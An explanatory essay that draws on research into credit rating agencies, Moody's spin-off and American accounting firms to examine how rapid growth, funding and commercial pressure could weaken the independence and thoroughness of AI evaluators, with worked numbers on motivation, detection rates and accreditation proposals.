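A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Like a verdict on an AI model, it is hard to judge when it is issued, because a bad bond may take years to default. Investors therefore had to trust that analysts were careful. As rating became a bigger business, the agencies changed who paid them and, in one case, who owned them. Researchers have measured what happened to the ratings.

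### When borrowers began to pay

Rating agencies used to charge investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

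Jiang and colleagues estimate that ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. This lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved \$51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that the fee mattered, since an honest change of standards should have affected other bonds too. The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, though, because S&P could have been too strict before.

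Ratings paid for by investors can also be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants slanted their ratings to suit the investor who was paying. They slanted them less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the result. An AI evaluator's donors may also hope for a particular answer, so donor funding is less likely to bias the evaluation when outsiders can check the evidence.

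### Moody's on the stock market

Dun & Bradstreet owned Moody's until October 2000, when it spun Moody's off as a separate listed company. In *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou compared Moody's ratings of new corporate bonds before and after the spin-off with those of S&P, whose ownership didn't change in these years. A notch is one step on the rating scale.

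| | 1995–1999 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| New bonds that both agencies rated | 5,722 | 2,783 |
| Moody's average rating compared with S&P's | 0.30 notches lower | 0.29 notches higher |

The shift of 0.59 notches was worth about \$260,000 a year in interest on an average bond. Kedia and colleagues found no change in S&P's ratings, so Moody's had apparently become more lenient. It was especially lenient toward large issuers and companies that also sold many structured products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. Its ratings also became worse at predicting defaults, relative to S&P's.

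This was a single event, so something else could have changed at Moody's at the same time, but the obvious alternative explanations don't fit well. The new chief executive had been in Moody's senior management since 1996, and Dun & Bradstreet was also spinning off businesses that had nothing to do with ratings. A third agency, Fitch, was expanding, but Moody's became more lenient even in industries where competition from Fitch had hardly changed.

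Former employees told investigators of the 2007 financial crisis that the listing had changed what Moody's rewarded. One described a shift from a culture like that of "a university academic department" to one that put revenue first. Another testified that analysts who went along with this got promotions, bigger bonuses and more stock, and that uncooperative ones got poor reviews. According to a newspaper account that Kedia and colleagues cite, one executive quadrupled Moody's share of the market for rating mortgage securities by replacing nearly all the group's analysts with others who would apply a new method. The executive said the quality of ratings mattered most, and Moody's chief executive denied seeing any particular difference in culture. The employees spoke after the crisis, when they had reason to blame their managers, so the comparison with S&P is stronger evidence than their accounts.

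Kedia and colleagues explain the change with a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in which a worker has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks then draw effort away from the others. Moody's could count revenue every quarter but might need years to learn whether a rating was any good. A listed AI evaluation firm would have a more extreme version of this problem, because its managers could count contracts but might never learn of a danger their staff had missed.

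One possible reason Moody's risked its reputation, its main asset, is that rules for banks, insurers and pension funds depended on credit ratings, so issuers needed a rating even if investors doubted it. Laws that require AI evaluations could have a similar effect, since developers would need a certificate whether or not anyone found it informative.

### Accounting firms that became businesses

The accounting historian Stephen Zeff traced a slower change among American auditors in a 2003 article, reprinted in his *Insights from Accounting History* (2010). The profession at first treated commercial behaviour as a disgrace. In 1922 its national institute banned certain kinds of self-promotion, and the next year the head of one of the largest firms and two of his partners resigned from the institute after being accused of advertising. Zeff considers the 1940s to the mid-1960s the height of the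 profession's reputation.

After that, the big firms expanded their consulting, the government pressed them to compete more, and they came to value growth and profit above professional standing. Partners had to bring in fees and keep clients happy while those clients' executives faced more pressure to report good earnings. Zeff concludes that auditors became more willing to compromise on questionable accounts. He later said, as quoted in Accountant.nl's *Stephen Zeff* (2012), that the firms had turned into "businesses that happened to market professional services".

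Zeff admits there is little evidence about what happened inside the firms. He relied on letters from insiders, court cases and public warnings by leaders of the profession, who may have remembered the past too fondly. *The History of Deprofessionalization in U.S. Public Accountancy, Part II* (2013) also notes that every profession lost some of its standing in the years before 2002, so accountants' own growth can't be the whole explanation. The history is still worrying for AI evaluation because auditors' licences, exams and code of conduct didn't stop the change.

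In both industries, losses eventually exposed the failures, as bonds defaulted and companies such as Enron had to restate their accounts. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes how American policy moved from leaving auditors mostly alone, to supervising the profession's self-regulation, to creating an independent body. Congress set up that body, the PCAOB, after the Enron scandal.

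AI evaluators who miss a rare danger may never face such a correction. But researchers could borrow part of the method used on Moody's, whose leniency showed in the gap between two ratings of the same bond before anyone knew which bonds would default. If two evaluators regularly assessed the same models, a change in the gap between their results after one was sold or found a new funder would be a warning sign. This comparison wouldn't reveal a decline that affected both evaluators equally.

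### How fast AI evaluation is growing

AI evaluation was still a small field at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that only a few developers took part and that most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to bring in six outside organisations between them. In a September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks every frontier company to embed several evaluators to cover different risks.

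Funding has grown even faster. METR raised its \$71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and Accenture then announced an investment that comes to at least \$400 million a year.

AI evaluators have far fewer staff than rating agencies. If five large developers each hosted four evaluation teams the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, the teams would need 120 people, more than three times METR's staff in September 2026.

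Governments are adding to the demand. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another creating a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked experts to recommend whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

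Large contractors are responding. Besides Accenture, Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Some White House officials and AI executives think the established safety groups are too close to the leading developers, which gives outsiders an opening.

Good evaluators will be hard to find at this speed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). For instance, a team can't audit how engineers build training environments if nobody on it understands that work.

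### A field that grows fivefold

The early members of a field like AI evaluation usually join because they care about the problem. Later members may join because it is a good career. Suppose 80 of 100 evaluators are motivated to search hard on a flat fee. If the field then grows to 500 and only 30 percent of the 400 newcomers are motivated, the motivated share falls from 80 percent to 40 percent.

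Motivated evaluators find a danger 80 percent of the time when it is there, and the others find it 30 percent of the time.

| | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 100 | 500 |
| Motivated evaluators | 80 | 200 |
| Motivated share | 80% | 40% |
| Average chance of finding a danger that is there | 70% | 50% |

The decline is purely a selection effect, since the original 80 are no less careful than before and no developer has put pressure on anyone. The reports look no different either, because both kinds of evaluator use the same template and usually write that they found nothing.

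Statistics for the whole field wouldn't reveal the problem either. If one model in ten is dangerous and there are no false alarms, the share of clean reports rises from 93 percent before the growth to 95 percent afterwards, while the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises from 3.2 to 5.3 percent. People could easily take the small increase in clean reports as a sign that models had become safer.

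More evaluators can still prevent more harm in total. If each evaluator tests ten models a year, the original 100 evaluators encounter 100 dangerous models and catch 70, while 500 evaluators encounter 500 and catch 250. The extra 180 are a gain if nobody would have tested those models otherwise. Growth is harmful if people become less careful because a model has passed an evaluation, or if the newcomers take over work that the original evaluators would have done.

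The assumption that only 30 percent of newcomers are motivated may be too pessimistic, since the career posters in Zambia didn't attract less prosocial recruits. But those recruits were applying for a modestly paid public job, and a consultancy may fill an evaluation team with people who applied to do something else.

### Keeping standards up during growth

An employer can try to select motivated people. If 80 percent of motivated applicants and 40 percent of the others pass a trial project, such as a week spent on tedious transcripts, the motivated share of new hires rises from 30 to 46 percent. Average detection in the enlarged field is then about 56 percent instead of 50. Employers would have to try out about 770 people to hire 400. The trial seems well worth doing, but it recovers less than a third of the detection lost as the field grew.

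Colleagues could have a larger effect if newcomers adopt the habits of the people around them. Suppose the field adds 100 people a year for four years, instead of 400 at once, and half of the unmotivated staff become motivated each year as long as most of their colleagues already are. When the last group arrives, 73 percent of the field is motivated and average detection is about 67 percent. If only one in ten becomes motivated each year, motivated evaluators are a minority by the second year. The mission sessions in Haripur raised health workers' visits by only about 16 percent, so assuming that half change each year looks optimistic. But slower growth gives whatever influence colleagues have more time to work.

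It also matters whose habits the newcomers adopt. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the developer and go to its staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. New evaluators would probably do better to spend their first months among other evaluators before working inside a company.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan for turning evaluators into a profession. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they are proposing rules for their own employers. The paper recommends an accreditation programme with a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus endorsements in specialties such as alignment or biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do technical work in a limited role. To expand quickly, the programme would train graduate students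 and other academics, many of whom already have the technical skills.

Courses and certificates can teach new evaluators what a proper search includes, which helps those with a sense of duty act on it. But they can also teach people just to follow a checklist. Zeff complained that American accounting textbooks had come to merely repeat the official rules, whereas those written before the 1970s took sides in controversies and criticised bad practice. He doubted that students taught from the newer books would become sceptical auditors. Trainee AI evaluators might learn more from looking for the mistake in an old evaluation that had seemed convincing than from memorising an approved list of tests.

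Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect audits and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It could inspect an audit by having a separate team repeat the work with the same access, much like the backchecks in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, but this is less useful by itself because careless evaluators tend to agree too.

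They also propose rating each audit on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out serious deception by it. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet. Publishing the level would show readers how deep an audit was supposed to go, which would make it harder to sell a light review as a thorough one. Someone would still have to check that the auditors had done the work.

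The paper urges public reports, at least every quarter, on how many audits the field can do and how good they are. Such reports could discourage legislators from requiring more audits than the field can do well. If a law requires 500 thorough audits when there are people to do only 100, evaluators will either turn clients away or audit less thoroughly, and a firm under pressure to grow will be tempted to do the second.

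Long-term pooled funding would ease that pressure. An evaluator with five years of guaranteed income could refuse rushed work and hire only as fast as it could train people. Pooling money from many sources would also let a small specialist stay independent without becoming a consultancy. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. Without a pool, an evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15 percent, and there are barely that many frontier developers. A large consultancy can meet the limit easily because it sells many other services, but Zeff thinks those services changed the accounting firms.

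### The case for growing anyway

Many people in the field would say that a small group of evaluators who believe in the mission is a greater danger than a large, ordinary profession. Brundage and colleagues argue that a broad pool of auditors brings more kinds of expertise, more varied methods and less risk that one organisation's blind spot becomes everyone's. A biologist who regards testing as just a job may recognise a danger that a devoted programmer would miss.

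Newcomers may also notice gaps that insiders no longer see. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security flaws. Booz Allen sells evaluations and so gains from pointing this out, but the criticism may still be right.

Better tools and training could compensate for weaker motivation. In the enlarged field, average detection would return to 70 percent if the unmotivated evaluators found 63 percent of dangers instead of 30. That improvement is large but not absurd for routine work. AI systems already read most of the transcripts in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and an evaluator who can have an AI read ten thousand transcripts needs less motivation to get through them. But evaluators still have to decide what the AI should look for and whether to trust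 its findings, and nobody can observe how much effort they put into those decisions.

A larger field also has enough people to test the same model twice. If two evaluators picked at random from the larger field searched independently, they would together find 75 percent of dangers, more than one evaluator from the original field would find. But if they used similar methods and the second found only a fifth of what the first missed, they would find 60 percent. A second search is therefore most valuable when the evaluators differ in training and approach, as they might if one came from a security contractor and the other from a research nonprofit.

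Rivals don't always keep one another honest, however. Kedia and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that both Moody's and S&P rated more leniently when competition from Fitch increased. The agencies were competing for issuers, and issuers prefer high ratings. AI evaluators who compete for developers' business could do the same, and a crowded market would make it easier for a developer to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

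Competition is more likely to improve evaluations if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators and those evaluators can publish their disagreements with each other. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter covers the second condition by asking companies to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ. An evaluator that carelessly reported no danger would then risk a rival publishing what it had missed.
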